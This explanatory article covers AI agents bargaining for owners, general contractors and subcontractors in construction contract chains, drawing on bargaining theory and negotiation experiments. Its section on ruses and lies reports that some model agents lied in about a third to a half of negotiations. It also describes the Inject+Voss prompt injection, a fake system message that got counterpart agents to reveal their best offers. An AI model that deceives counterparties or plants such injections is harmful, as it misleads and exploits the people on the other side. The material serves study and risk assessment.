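# AI agents for opposed parties in construction contract chains

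## The chain of contracts on a building project

A construction contract chain is the series of contracts that runs from a project's owner to a general contractor and on to subcontractors and suppliers. In the prime contract, the owner agrees to pay for the building and the general contractor agrees to deliver all of it, usually by a set date. The general contractor then hires other firms, through subcontracts, to do much of the physical work. Subcontractors hire firms in turn, so a large job can have several levels of subcontracts.

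The firms in a chain depend on each other, but on many points they want opposite things. A roofer cannot start until the steel is up. But every dollar the general contractor saves on the roofing subcontract is a dollar less for the roofer, and when the steel arrives three weeks late, somebody has to pay for the delay. So the firms argue about price before they sign, about risk while they draft the contract, and about who is to blame for problems during much of the rest of the job.

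AI agents can now do some of that arguing. An AI agent is an AI system that acts for a person or firm, called its principal, for instance by making offers, drafting clauses or preparing claims. What the agent can win, and from whom, depends on the principal's place in the chain.

### Who contracts with whom

The owner of a warehouse normally has no contract with the electrician who wires it. Under the doctrine of privity, only the parties to a contract can generally sue on it or owe duties under it. An owner unhappy with the wiring therefore pursues the general contractor, and so does an unpaid electrician.

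Owners choose this arrangement mostly because it gives them one firm to hold responsible. If the wiring runs late and the ceiling crew stands idle, the owner doesn't have to work out which of two trades caused the problem, because the general contractor answers for both. The general contractor also coordinates the trades, which takes staff and experience that most owners lack. It charges for this and usually chooses the subcontractors. A minority of owners sign with each trade directly and coordinate the work themselves.

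The architect or engineer is usually outside the chain, hired by the owner under a separate contract. On many American projects, the designer also certifies the general contractor's bills and gives the first ruling on the contractor's claims, though the two have no contract with each other.

Privity has exceptions, several of which protect subcontractors from non-payment. In American states, an unpaid subcontractor can usually place a lien on the owner's private property. Subcontractors cannot place liens on federal buildings, so on larger federal projects the general contractor has to post a payment bond that they can claim against. English owners often ask important subcontractors for a collateral warranty, a separate contract that lets the owner sue them directly over defects.

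Flow-down clauses link the contracts in the chain by binding subcontractors to duties in the prime contract. If the prime contract requires the general contractor to keep cost records for six years, a flow-down clause in the electrician's subcontract puts the same duty on the electrician, who had no part in negotiating it and may not have read it.

Each month the electrician bills the general contractor for the work it has done, and the general contractor includes that bill in its own payment application to the owner. Once the designer has certified the amount, the owner pays the general contractor, which then pays the electrician. The owner and the general contractor each typically hold back part of what they owe, often 5 or 10 percent, until the end of the job.

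Claims move up the chain. Suppose the owner's architect moves a loading dock and the electrician has to reroute its conduit. The electrician cannot bill the owner, so it claims against the general contractor, which then tries to recover the same money from the owner. Notice clauses require a party to report a claim within a fixed time, and often bar claims reported late. The American Institute of Architects' published general conditions give the general contractor 21 days. If the electrician also had 21 days, the general contractor could receive a valid claim on the last day and have no time left to pass it on to the owner, so subcontracts tend to set a shorter period.

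The general contractor sells to the owner and buys from the electrician, so it may tell the electrician that the conduit claim is weak and, in the same week, tell the owner that it is strong. An agent working for a general contractor would have both roles.

### The warehouse and its prices

Take a warehouse with an owner, a general contractor and an electrical subcontractor. The owner will pay up to $1.00m for the electrical package, meaning the lighting, power supply and panels. The work costs the subcontractor $0.86m. Managing it costs the general contractor $0.05m. (Real owners tend to have a budget for the whole building and no separate ceiling for the wiring, but one package is easier to follow.)

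A reservation price is the worst price at which a party still prefers a deal to no deal. Here $1.00m is the owner's and $0.86m is the subcontractor's. The surplus from a deal is the buyer's highest acceptable price less the seller's lowest, and with a general contractor in the middle its management cost comes off as well:

$1.00m − $0.86m − $0.05m = $0.09m

Two prices determine how the three parties split that $90,000. If the owner pays the general contractor $0.97m for the package, and the general contractor pays the subcontractor $0.89m, each of the three comes out $30,000 ahead. If the subcontract price is $20,000 higher, the subcontractor gains $20,000, and the gain comes entirely from the general contractor. The owner is unaffected and may never hear about the change. None of the three starts out knowing all the figures. The subcontractor's cost and the owner's ceiling are both private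 information, meaning facts that bear on the deal but that only one side knows.

So far the prices are fixed, meaning that the contractor promises the work for a set sum whatever it turns out to cost. Under a cost-plus contract the payer instead reimburses the contractor's actual costs and adds a fee. Many pricing terms fit one formula, in which C is the actual cost:

payment = a + b × C

With b at 0, the contract is fixed-price and the contractor bears any overrun. With b at 1, it is cost-plus with a fixed fee of a, and the payer bears any overrun. Suppose copper prices push the subcontractor's cost from $0.86m to $0.92m. Under a fixed price of $0.89m, the subcontractor's $30,000 profit becomes a $30,000 loss. Under cost-plus with a $30,000 fee, it still earns $30,000, and the general contractor's bill rises from $0.89m to $0.95m. If the two agree to split overruns equally (b at 0.5), the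 general contractor pays $0.92m and the subcontractor breaks even. A common hybrid in American building is the guaranteed maximum price, which works as cost-plus up to a cap and as a fixed price beyond it.

The choice also affects what the parties fight about. On a fixed price, the contractor gets more money by showing that some work was never in the price, so the parties argue over drawings and scope. On cost-plus, scope matters less, and the payer worries about whether the hours and invoices are real and necessary. An agent would search drawing revisions for extras in the first case, and assemble or challenge invoices in the second. The two links can also be priced differently, as when a general contractor works for the owner on cost-plus but holds its electrician to a fixed price.

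Parties seldom write these terms from scratch. They start from a standard form and amend it:

- The American Institute of Architects (AIA) publishes the best-known family of forms for private building in the United States, with matching documents for the prime contract, its general conditions and the subcontract.
- ConsensusDocs is a rival American family that a coalition of owners', contractors', subcontractors' and sureties' associations drafts jointly.
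- FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, issues the colour-coded books that parties use on many cross-border and development-bank projects.
- The NEC contracts, which came out of Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers and are common in British public works, oblige both sides to warn each other early of problems and include options for sharing overruns.

None of these contract families was written with AI agents in mind. Loring (2026), a construction lawyer writing for ConsensusDocs, argues that AI tools bring risks that most construction contracts do not anticipate, such as scheduling software that predicts with high confidence a delay that never comes. Few firms have filled this gap themselves. Loring's law firm, Jones Walker, surveyed 125 US construction executives, and 7% said they routinely put AI-specific terms in project or vendor contracts, according to Contractor's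 *Construction AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and Cybersecurity Controls* (2026). A law firm has an interest in selling such terms, but the figure is so low that this hardly affects the conclusion.

### From tender to final payment

Construction lawyers have begun to sort the effects of AI by stage of the job. *AI in Construction*, an industry conference session by Abeyta, Ehrlich and colleagues (2026), uses three stages: bidding, performing the work, and changes, claims and disputes. Drafting the contract deserves its own stage between the first two, because the terms that parties sign determine much of what they can claim later.

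A job starts with a tender, in which the owner sends out drawings and specifications and invites general contractors to bid. Each bidder asks electricians, roofers and other trades for quotes, picks among them and adds its own costs and margin, often in the last hours before the deadline. The winner may then press its subcontractors for a lower price. Agents can act at each of these points by counting light fittings on the drawings, building an estimate, comparing quotes, or making and answering offers. Samsami's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* cites a 2026 industry survey with 951 responses from across the United States, in which 23% of firms applied AI to estimating and 45% applied it to office and administrative work.

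During bidding, one firm's mistake can also end up in another firm's price. Samsami cites research outside construction on systems of several language-model agents, in which a substantial share of failures arose when one agent handed work to the next. Even if each agent has a competent owner, nobody is placed to notice when an agent treats an earlier agent's error as fact. The agents in that research cooperated inside one system, but in a tender the work passes between firms, and the receiving firm has no right to inspect how the other reached its figure. If the electrician's estimating agent misses a row of panels, the general contractor may build the low quote into a fixed price for the project owner.

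The parties next draft and sign the prime contract, then the subcontracts. An agent can compare a proposed contract with the standard form, flag clauses that move risk onto its principal and write alternatives. Construction Executive's *The Use of AI in Construction Contracts* describes specialised tools, including Document Crunch and Spellbook, that analyse past negotiations, show a party where a changed term would help it most and propose the wording. The user still has to decide whether to send it.

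It is harder to say how far that person should trust the suggestion. Samsami cites tests in which commercial legal research tools, built to look up their sources, gave invented answers on 17 to 33% of queries. Those tests put legal research questions to models that are now well out of date, so the numbers are a poor guide to how a contract tool performs today. Samsami also draws a more lasting point from them, that a wrong answer about a contract provision looks just like a right one.

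Once work begins, monthly billing requires many small decisions about money, such as whether 40% of the conduit was really in place on the 30th or whether the switchgear on the invoice reached the site. *How AI Agents are Transforming Construction*, a guide by Tell, Siegel and colleagues from the construction software company Procore, lists agents that look for anomalies in subcontractors' payment applications, match material orders against deliveries and grant initial approvals within limits that the user sets. A general contractor's agent with that authority goes beyond reading documents and makes a first decision on an electrician's payment. The guide is a vendor's description of a product category, and it gives no figures on how many firms switch the approvals on.

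Nearly every job then changes. Every construction contract is an incomplete contract, meaning that it does not cover every circumstance that may arise. The ground may turn out to be wet, or a warehouse's tenant may want charging points for forty delivery vans. The parties usually handle this with a change order, an agreed written change to the work, the price or the completion date after signing. By then, replacing the other party is expensive. The owner wants to avoid bringing in a second electrician to finish a half-wired building, and the electrician has already committed crews and material. An agent for the party doing the work could spot that a revised drawing adds work, price the extra and send notice before the deadline. The other party's agent could check whether the drawings already showed the item. Procore already sells a product for this stage.

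When the parties cannot agree on a change, it becomes a claim, and the side with better records tends to do better. To claim for delay, people must assemble site diaries, emails, schedules and photographs into an account of who delayed whom, which is slow and expensive. If agents can do this cheaply, claims once too small to pursue become worthwhile. Unresolved claims go to mediation, arbitration or court, and an AI system can now act as arbitrator in some construction cases decided on documents alone.

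At the end of the project, the parties inspect the building and the contractor fixes the defects they list. The owner then makes the final payment, which includes the money it has held back. On the AIA forms, a contractor that accepts final payment gives up any claim it has not already made in writing and listed as unsettled. The weeks before final payment are therefore a natural time for the contractor's agent to search years of correspondence for claims the contractor forgot to make.

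### How far firms have delegated

Samsami offers a useful way to judge how much authority a firm has handed to an agent, by looking at what the agent may read and write. An agent that reads a subcontract and drafts a comment for a lawyer changes nothing until the lawyer acts. An agent that can write an approval into the payment system has more authority, because it can make a change itself, and one that can send a binding offer to another firm has still more.

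Some large buyers outside construction, including Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone, already use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Buyers of that size make many similar purchases, so they can set limits once and reuse them. The same approach may not work for the electrical package for a warehouse, which is a one-off priced from a particular set of drawings.

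Cases with agents on both sides come mainly from experiments. MIT Sloan researchers ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents in a competition with set scenarios. MIT IDE's *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* describes NegotiateAI, a student-built marketplace for fresh produce. Sellers post stock and buyers post demand, and an algorithm checks whether their terms overlap on price, quantity, timing, location and quality. If a deal looks possible, the algorithm opens a negotiation between their agents. Those five variables describe a truckload of lettuce fairly well, but an electrical subcontract also includes a few hundred pages of drawings and conditions.

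In construction, AI products mostly review documents and prepare positions that people then take. Surveys of the industry give figures for AI use that seem contradictory because they count different things. Every firm in the Jones Walker survey was using, piloting or exploring AI, but "exploring" can involve very little. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors' worldwide survey, with 1,883 responses from construction, distinguished between levels of use. *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* (Storey, Sawhney and Pitman, 2026) reports that 39% of organisations were running early pilots, 19% were using AI regularly in specific processes and about 4% reported widespread or full use.

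The consulting firm Berkeley Research Group (BRG) published its own survey in October 2026. *AI reshapes construction teams more often than it cuts jobs* (Loria, 2026) reports the North American results. Over two-thirds of respondents had invested at least $250,000 in AI in the previous two years, and 37% had spent $1m or more, but only 15% said they had fully integrated it. While 46% had changed the structure of their teams because of AI and 38% had retrained people, 18% had added jobs in some areas and 11% had cut them. The return on this investment remains unclear, according to BRG's *Construction Firms Are Investing Millions in AI* (2026). The 15% is still well above the surveyors' figure of less than 1% for full integration. This may be partly because firms that spend this much on AI are unlikely to be typical of the industry. "Fully integrated" also probably meant different things to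 the two groups.

Loria reports that, in BRG's survey, construction lagged behind other industries in having policies for human oversight of AI. Consistent with this, only 47% of executives in Jones Walker's survey had a written policy on AI use. A missing policy does little harm while an agent summarises meeting notes. It matters more once the agent can approve a bill or send a notice to another firm, because someone needs to have decided what the agent may concede and who checks it.

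None of these figures measures how many firms let an agent bargain. The closest is from Building Design+Construction's *AEC report reveals firms are in the throes of AI transition*, in which 17% of architecture, engineering and construction firms said they were developing their own agentic workflows. Those workflows could do almost anything from filing drawings to answering bids. Contractors seem to hope for help with routine work such as filing. In an autumn 2025 survey of 235 US contractors, which Construction Owners' *Survey* (2025) summarises, 85% expected AI to cut time spent on repetitive tasks.

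In no publicly known building project have AI agents bargained for both sides. This is limited evidence that no such project exists, because firms in this industry keep their negotiations private and would have little reason to announce one. Still, there are reasons to expect construction to adopt such agents late. Storey and colleagues note that construction data resets at the end of every project, and that each investment has to be justified on an individual job, whereas a property company can use one tool across a whole portfolio.

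The first case may also be hard to recognise. A subcontractor's software drafts the monthly payment application, and the general contractor's agent checks it, then either approves it within the agent's spending limit or sends it back with a lower figure. If the subcontractor's software then revises and resubmits the claim, the two agents are bargaining over money, even though neither firm decided to let them.

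## How two AI agents bargain over a price

The simplest thing for two agents to bargain over is a single price. Take the link between the general contractor and the electrical subcontractor on the warehouse job, and suppose the owner has already agreed to pay $0.97m for the electrical package. After its $0.05m management cost, the general contractor's reservation price at this link is $0.92m. The subcontractor's is still $0.86m, which leaves the two firms a surplus of:

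$0.92m − $0.86m = $0.06m

Outside offers change the surplus. If another electrician had quoted $0.90m for the same work, the general contractor would not pay the first electrician more than that, and the surplus would fall to $40,000.

Researchers have studied how agents bargain over a price through economic theory, simulations and one small market in second-hand goods, but not in construction.

### Patience and private information

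*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) shows how two fully informed parties would divide a surplus if they took turns making offers. In the best-known version, each party has a discount factor, d, which reflects how much it loses by waiting. With d at 0.95, a dollar agreed in the next round is worth 95 cents now.

Suppose party 1 makes the first offer. Call the share it keeps x, and call the share that party 2 would keep if it were making the offer y. Party 2 can always reject and make its own offer in the next round, which is worth d2 × y to it today. Party 1 therefore has to give away d2 × y and no more, so x = 1 − d2 × y. The same reasoning in party 2's position gives y = 1 − d1 × x. Putting the two together:

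x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)

Suppose the general contractor's discount factor is 0.95 and the subcontractor's is 0.90. If the general contractor makes the first offer, it keeps 69% of the surplus, or about $41,400 of the $60,000, at a price of roughly $878,600. If the subcontractor makes the first offer instead, it keeps 34% rather than 31%, and the price rises by only about $2,100. Patience affects the price far more here than who makes the first offer. A subcontractor with idle crews and a loan to service is impatient in this sense, so it would get a poor price even from a polite counterparty.

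Rubinstein also studied a version in which each round costs each party a fixed sum. The result is harsher, because a party that makes the first offer and has the lower cost takes everything, however small the difference in cost. Automating may not be enough to give a firm this advantage. An agent makes an extra round of haggling almost free, but it does nothing to reduce the larger costs of waiting on a building job, which are idle crews, expiring supplier quotes and a delayed start.

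In Rubinstein's model the parties agree at once, since both can calculate where the bargaining would end. Real bargaining drags on or fails largely because each side is guessing at the other's limit. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that, under fairly general conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a deal every time one would be worthwhile. The conditions are that each party's reservation price is private, either party may walk away, and no outsider adds money. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) notes that the theorem applies when the gains from trade are uncertain. If everyone knew that the subcontractor's cost was below $0.90m and the general contractor's limit was above $0.90m, a fixed price of $0.90m would always work.

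In the standard example, each firm knows only that the other's reservation price lies between $0.80m and $1.00m, with every figure equally likely. The best possible procedure then produces a deal only when the surplus is at least a quarter of that range, or $50,000. On average, it captures 27/32 of the available surplus, or about 84%.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that a simple game can reach this maximum. Both sides submit a sealed figure, and if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade halfway between. The buyer bids below its limit, and the seller asks for more than its cost. In equilibrium, a general contractor with a limit of $920,000 bids about $897,000, a subcontractor with a cost of $860,000 asks $890,000, and they sign at about $893,000. If the subcontractor's cost had been $880,000, it would have asked about $903,000 and they would not have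 made a deal, even though the contractor's limit was $40,000 above that cost.

More skilled agents don't remove this loss, because it comes from each party's incentive to misstate its limit. Even a neutral AI mediator would face it unless it could check the parties' figures.

### Concession rules in older software

Programmers built negotiating software long before language models existed. They mostly avoided computing equilibria, which requires knowing a lot about the other side, and gave their programs rules of thumb for when to concede. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, set out a widely used family of such rules in the late 1990s, for programs buying and selling business services. The time-dependent rule needs an opening offer, a limit and a deadline T. In a simple form, the offer in round t is:

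offer = opening + (limit − opening) × (t / T)^(1/β)

The number β sets how an agent spreads its concessions over the rounds. Suppose the general contractor's agent opens at $0.80m, has a limit of $0.92m and can bargain for ten rounds. With β at 1, it concedes steadily and offers $0.86m in round five. With β at 0.5, it has moved only a quarter of the way to its limit by then, to $0.83m, and makes most of its concessions later. With β at 2, it concedes early and is already offering about $0.885m in round five.

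If the subcontractor's agent lowers its price steadily from $980,000 toward $860,000 and the general contractor's agent raises its offer steadily, the two meet at $890,000. If the general contractor's agent concedes late instead, they meet at about $881,000, which saves the general contractor about $9,000. If both agents concede late, the price is $890,000 again, but the deal takes longer.

Deadlines matter even more. If the subcontractor's agent has to finish by round six, the other can wait until round ten, and both concede at a steady rate, they meet at about $868,000. This matches Rubinstein's conclusion that the more patient side gets a better deal, though the rule is much cruder than his model.

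Other tactics in the same family copy the counterparty's last concession or respond to how much of some resource is left. With all of them, a firm can read its agent's settings and know how it will behave. A language model has no β to look up. Instead, the firm gives it written instructions, often called a prompt, and the model generates both the offer and the text that accompanies it.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that represent consumers against parties such as insurers and landlords, shows what these instructions can contain. The agent receives a figure it may accept at once and a reservation value it must never go below. In nearly half the situations, the instructions also forbid it to mention a particular sensitive fact that would be tempting to use. The agent can stop and ask its principal, or escalate, but it must decide when to do so.

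### How well language models bargain

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 simulated negotiations over a supply contract between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller with a production cost of 30 per unit bargained with a buyer that resold at 60, and the two had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high, around 80 units, or low, around 40. Liang and Xu gave the agents every other number and the formula for profit, told them to refuse any deal that would lose them money, and compared the results with what perfectly rational bargainers would have done.

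The main results come from 2,160 of these negotiations, in which each model faced a copy of itself:

| Model tier | Reached a deal | Average rounds | Surplus captured | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Middle | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Weakest | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 6.5% |
| Rational benchmark | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | none |

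The 98.9% agreement rate came from a game to which Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply, because a profitable deal always existed and both agents had the numbers to see that. The rate is therefore little reassurance about the warehouse package, where neither side can be sure that a profitable deal exists.

The agents needed more than twice as many rounds as the benchmark. If each round reduced the value of a deal as much as the discount factors in the prompts implied, the delay would destroy between 21% and 34% of the surplus. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test rather than a real loss, since agents trade offers in seconds. Extra rounds would become expensive for a contractor mainly if a person had to approve each offer.

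Most of the loss-making deals came from poor arithmetic. In 109 of 138 cases, a buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods, despite the instruction to refuse. Two older models that do not reason step by step before answering, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accounted for nearly all of them, and over a third of GPT-4o-mini's deals lost money for one side. Firms buying a current model can largely disregard that figure, but it still matters to a firm whose software vendor runs a small, old model to save money. A separate program that recalculates the profit before the agent may accept a deal is an easy safeguard. The 0.0% figure for the strongest models also has a small exception. When Liang and Xu matched the top models of different companies against each other, 3 of 1,440 deals lost money for one side, each time with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the seller.

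The split of the surplus depended on which models were bargaining. When models faced copies of themselves, the buyer took an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Against other companies' models, Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48% of the surplus as a seller and Qwen3-Max kept 27%. If those shares carried over to the warehouse, which is a big assumption, the choice of model would be worth about $12,000 to the electrician. Within one company's range, the stronger model did better whether buying or selling. These rankings apply to specific versions, several of which have since been replaced. Liang and Xu expect the rankings to shift with each update, but think differences between providers are more likely to persist in some form.

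Patience shifted the shares in the direction Rubinstein's model predicts, but by less than it predicts. When the prompts made the seller patient and the buyer impatient, the buyer got 40% of the surplus, compared with a predicted share of about 13%. With the roles reversed, the buyer got 71%, compared with a predicted 91%. The agents seem to tend toward an even split. Making the first offer had almost no effect. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in buyers' shares to patience, but the factors in that calculation explained only about 15% of the total variation. Most of the variation came from other factors, including the choice of provider, which the calculation left out.

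The principal can also choose how patient the prompt makes it appear. A person desperate for work tends to show it, but a firm can instruct its agent to bargain as though it had a full order book. When delay was moderately costly to the principal, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if the prompt overstated the principal's patience. However, Liang and Xu gave each agent both sides' patience figures, so the counterparty took the false one as fact. A general contractor's agent would have no such assurance, and nobody has tested whether overstating patience still works without it.

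### Ruses, warmth and lies

Liang and Xu's agents all worked from a common set of instructions, whereas people in the MIT competition wrote their own. Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues held the competition in February 2025 and published the results in PNAS in 2026. By Liang and Xu's count, 286 people submitted prompts and the agents played 182,812 negotiations. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes three scenarios: a buyer and seller haggling over a chair, a landlord and tenant agreeing a lease, and a recruiter and candidate discussing a job. The judges scored agents on the value they claimed for themselves, the value each pair created together, the impression they left and their efficiency.

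The prompt for NegoMate, the overall winner, made the model work through its role, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before it made an offer. MIT Sloan points out that any negotiation textbook recommends this preparation and that people rarely manage it every time, while NegoMate did it in each of its nearly 400 negotiations. A contractor pricing thirty packages in the week before a tender closes would benefit from the same consistency.

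An agent called Inject+Voss used prompt injection, which means planting text that a model mistakes for legitimate instructions. It sent its counterpart a message that looked like an instruction from the system running the negotiation. The message asked for three offers, from an opening bid to a best and final one, with the assurance that the answers "will not be visible to me, so be as honest as possible." Many agents complied. Inject+Voss then bargained normally, and whenever it received an offer worse than the best and final one it had seen, it asked how it was supposed to accept that, a favourite question of the negotiation author Chris Voss.

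Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value, but it missed the overall prize because it ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction. A firm that wants only one cheap contract might not mind that. If the general contractor's agent used the same method to learn that the electrician would accept as little as $865,000, the electrician's profit could fall to $5,000, compared with $30,000 under an even split. Such a crude message may work less well on newer models, but it is safer to keep the reservation price from the agent that negotiates with the other firm and have a separate program approve or block each offer.

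Tough agents did less well than many entrants expected. One agent, The Art of the Deal, was told to win by ruthless tactics, and counterparts walked away so often that it struggled to claim value. Therapist 2.0, which was told to build rapport and then use whatever it learned to get the best deal, did well on nearly every measure. Across the competition, warm agents reached more deals, while dominant agents claimed more value in the deals they reached. Because entrants wrote their own prompts, some of the warm agents' advantage may come from other good choices in those prompts.

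Curhan also told Walsh that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because a party with poor alternatives will keep negotiating however the other side behaves. Many subcontractors are in this position.

An agent can also be tough without being rude. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had nine language models divide sets of items with each other and with simple programs. A rigid, tough program exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models they tested. Whether toughness works probably depends on whether the counterparty will walk away. A model that prefers a bad deal to no deal will concede more to an opponent that refuses to move, so the general contractor's old-fashioned agent, which concedes late, would do well against it.

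Some agents also lie. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected more than 25,000 transcripts of agents playing negotiation exercises from business school courses. They used other language models to judge whether each agent had lied, with human ratings as a check. Google's Gemini-3-Pro had a lie rate of about 40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about 34% and xAI's Grok-4 about 11%. Rates often rose when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23% in exercises with several issues to 50% in those about price alone, and the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini-high rose from 6% to 47%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents haggling only over price have little to argue with except claims that nobody can check, such as a rival quote or a rising cost.

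Going from equal lie rates to the widest possible gap was associated with a small gain for the agent that lied more, about 3 percentage points of the surplus, or about $1,900 on the electrical package. That gain is small compared with the risk that the subcontractor discovers an invented rival quote, particularly if the general contractor wants it to bid on the next job. A firm that doesn't want its agent to bluff should say so in the prompt, and should still read some of the transcripts.

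The results on walking away are more reassuring in PieArena, where most of the thirteen models almost never accepted a deal worse than their best alternative. The lowest-scoring model, ERNIE-4.5, avoided such deals 95% of the time. But Zhu and colleagues had first screened out models that could not reliably walk away when no good deal was possible, so these results cover only models that had already passed a similar test.

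### The people behind the agents

Unlike most of these experiments, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) let participants gain or lose things of their own. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings on an internal marketplace. Claude interviewed each person for under ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what price, and then the agents bargained with no further human involvement. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one that got a participant the same snowboard he already owned.

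Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, each participant had an even chance of having Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, as their agent instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so these differences were 12 to 13%. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

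The people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as other people rated theirs, and of the 28 people who were represented once by each model, 11 preferred the bundle Haiku got them. They were trading items like bikes and ping-pong balls, whose prices most people roughly know. A subcontractor whose agent settles at $875,000 has even less information to judge its deal by, because it will never see what a better agent would have got for the same package.

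Telling the agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. The study was small and its participants were colleagues trading with each other, so it could easily have missed an effect. Still, the result fits the other evidence that the numbers in an agent's instructions matter more than the bargaining style requested.

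In another experiment, the person behind the agent mattered much more. For *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write the instructions for buyers' and sellers' agents in an experimental market, and compared the results with those of people bargaining directly. The spread of outcomes was, if anything, wider with agents, even though the same kind of software bargained for everyone. Who wrote an agent's instructions mattered as much as the information or code the agents shared, and often more. The writer's gender and personality helped to predict how well an agent did, although the agents had no access to this information, and some of the patterns were the reverse of those in human bargaining.

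Imas, Lee and Misra use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to get an agent to pursue what one wants, and they found that people varied a lot in this ability. This seems to conflict with Project Deal, where model quality mattered but bargaining style did not. Much of the gap is probably due to how the agents were instructed. Participants in *Agentic Interactions* wrote their own instructions unaided, while in Project Deal Anthropic built every agent's instructions from a short interview conducted by the same model, which would even out differences in how well people write prompts.

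A building firm is closer to the first case if it uses a vendor's product that asks a fixed set of questions, and closer to the second if it buys a general-purpose model and lets an estimator instruct it. Either way, a large general contractor is likely to reuse one set of instructions for many packages. If those instructions are poor, it will lose a little on every package, whereas thirty human buyers would make different mistakes.

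### From a chair to an electrical package

Some of these findings should carry over to construction because they depend more on the agent than on the goods. A model that cannot calculate its profit on widgets will not be able to do so on conduit, and an agent that reveals its reservation price in a chair sale could also reveal it in a tender. The figures for each side's share carry over much less well because of how building contracts work.

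One reason is that most of these games have one issue or a handful, far fewer than an electrical subcontract, in which the payment terms alone can be worth fighting over. If the general contractor holds back 10% of an $890,000 price until the end of the job, that $89,000 is more than the whole surplus the two firms were bargaining over. At 8% interest, the delay costs the subcontractor about $7,000 a year, so an agent that wins $5,000 on the price but concedes the retention leaves the subcontractor worse off after a year.

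Having more issues to negotiate may also change how agents compare with people. Zhu and colleagues had business students bargain with GPT-5. The agent took 60% of the surplus when bargaining over the price of a property. It took 46% when bargaining over a job offer with several terms, and the difference from the students' share was not statistically significant. The number of issues may not explain the change, because the students had received extra coaching before the job exercise and its format was different. Even so, a contractor should be wary of choosing an agent to negotiate a complex subcontract based on its record of bargaining over price alone.

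A more basic problem is that the agents in the simulations were given the exact value of each deal to them. Liang and Xu's seller had a cost of exactly 30, but an electrician's cost of $860,000 is an estimate from drawings. If the true cost is 5% above the estimate, or $43,000 more, a price of $890,000 produces a loss of $13,000 instead of the expected profit of $30,000. The program that checks each deal for profit would still have approved this one, because it can only compare the price with the estimate. The firm learns the true cost months later, after its crews have done the work.

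In their simulations, Liang and Xu also left out the approval steps, cost databases and human sign-offs that companies put around procurement software, to see how the models behaved on their own. Their results are therefore a poor forecast of how often a well-run firm would sign a bad contract, but a fair guide to what those checks need to catch.

Finally, nearly all of these games end, and are scored, when the parties agree. On the warehouse job, the agreement starts a year or more of work in which the subcontractor decides how many electricians to send, how carefully they work and how hard to press for extra money each time a drawing changes. ContractSim, a simulation that belongs with the discussion of change orders, is a rare attempt to follow agents after the contract is signed. In most of the other games, an agent that got the subcontractor down to $865,000 would earn a near-perfect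 score for the general contractor. But the general contractor would then have to rely on a firm with $5,000 of profit left in the job and a strong incentive to seek more.

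## Bargaining up and down the chain

A general contractor has to agree on one price with the owner and another with the electrician. The most it can pay the electrician depends on what the owner will pay, and the least it can charge the owner depends on what the electrician wants. The three parties can therefore miss a deal that would have left them all better off, even if every agent bargains competently.

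### Stacked mark-ups

Suppose the subcontractor and the general contractor each tell their agent to add 8% to cost. On the warehouse job, the subcontractor's price is:

$0.86m × 1.08 = $0.929m

The general contractor adds its $0.05m management cost, and then 8% of the total:

($0.929m + $0.05m) × 1.08 = $1.057m

The owner will pay at most $1.00m, which leaves $90,000 of surplus to share. The two mark-ups come to about $147,000, so the deal fails. If both firms add 3% instead, the price is $0.964m and the owner accepts. The subcontractor then gains about $26,000, the general contractor $28,000 and the owner $36,000. The most that both firms can add without losing the deal is just under 5% each.

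A single firm that did both jobs at a cost of $0.91m could add an 8% mark-up, charge $0.983m and win the work. The chain fails because each firm sets its mark-up without regard to the other's.

The economist Joseph Spengler analysed this problem, now called double marginalisation, in *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (1950). It arises even when each firm chooses its most profitable price rather than following a crude rule. Suppose both firms know only that the owner's ceiling lies between $0.91m and $1.09m, with every figure equally likely, and each names one final price. A single firm doing all the work would do best by asking $1.00m, and would win the job half the time. With two firms, the electrician's best quote is $0.95m, which brings the general contractor's costs to $1.00m. The contractor's best price is then $1.045m, which the owner accepts only a quarter of the time. The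 firms' combined expected profit falls from $45,000 to $33,750, and the owner is worse off too.

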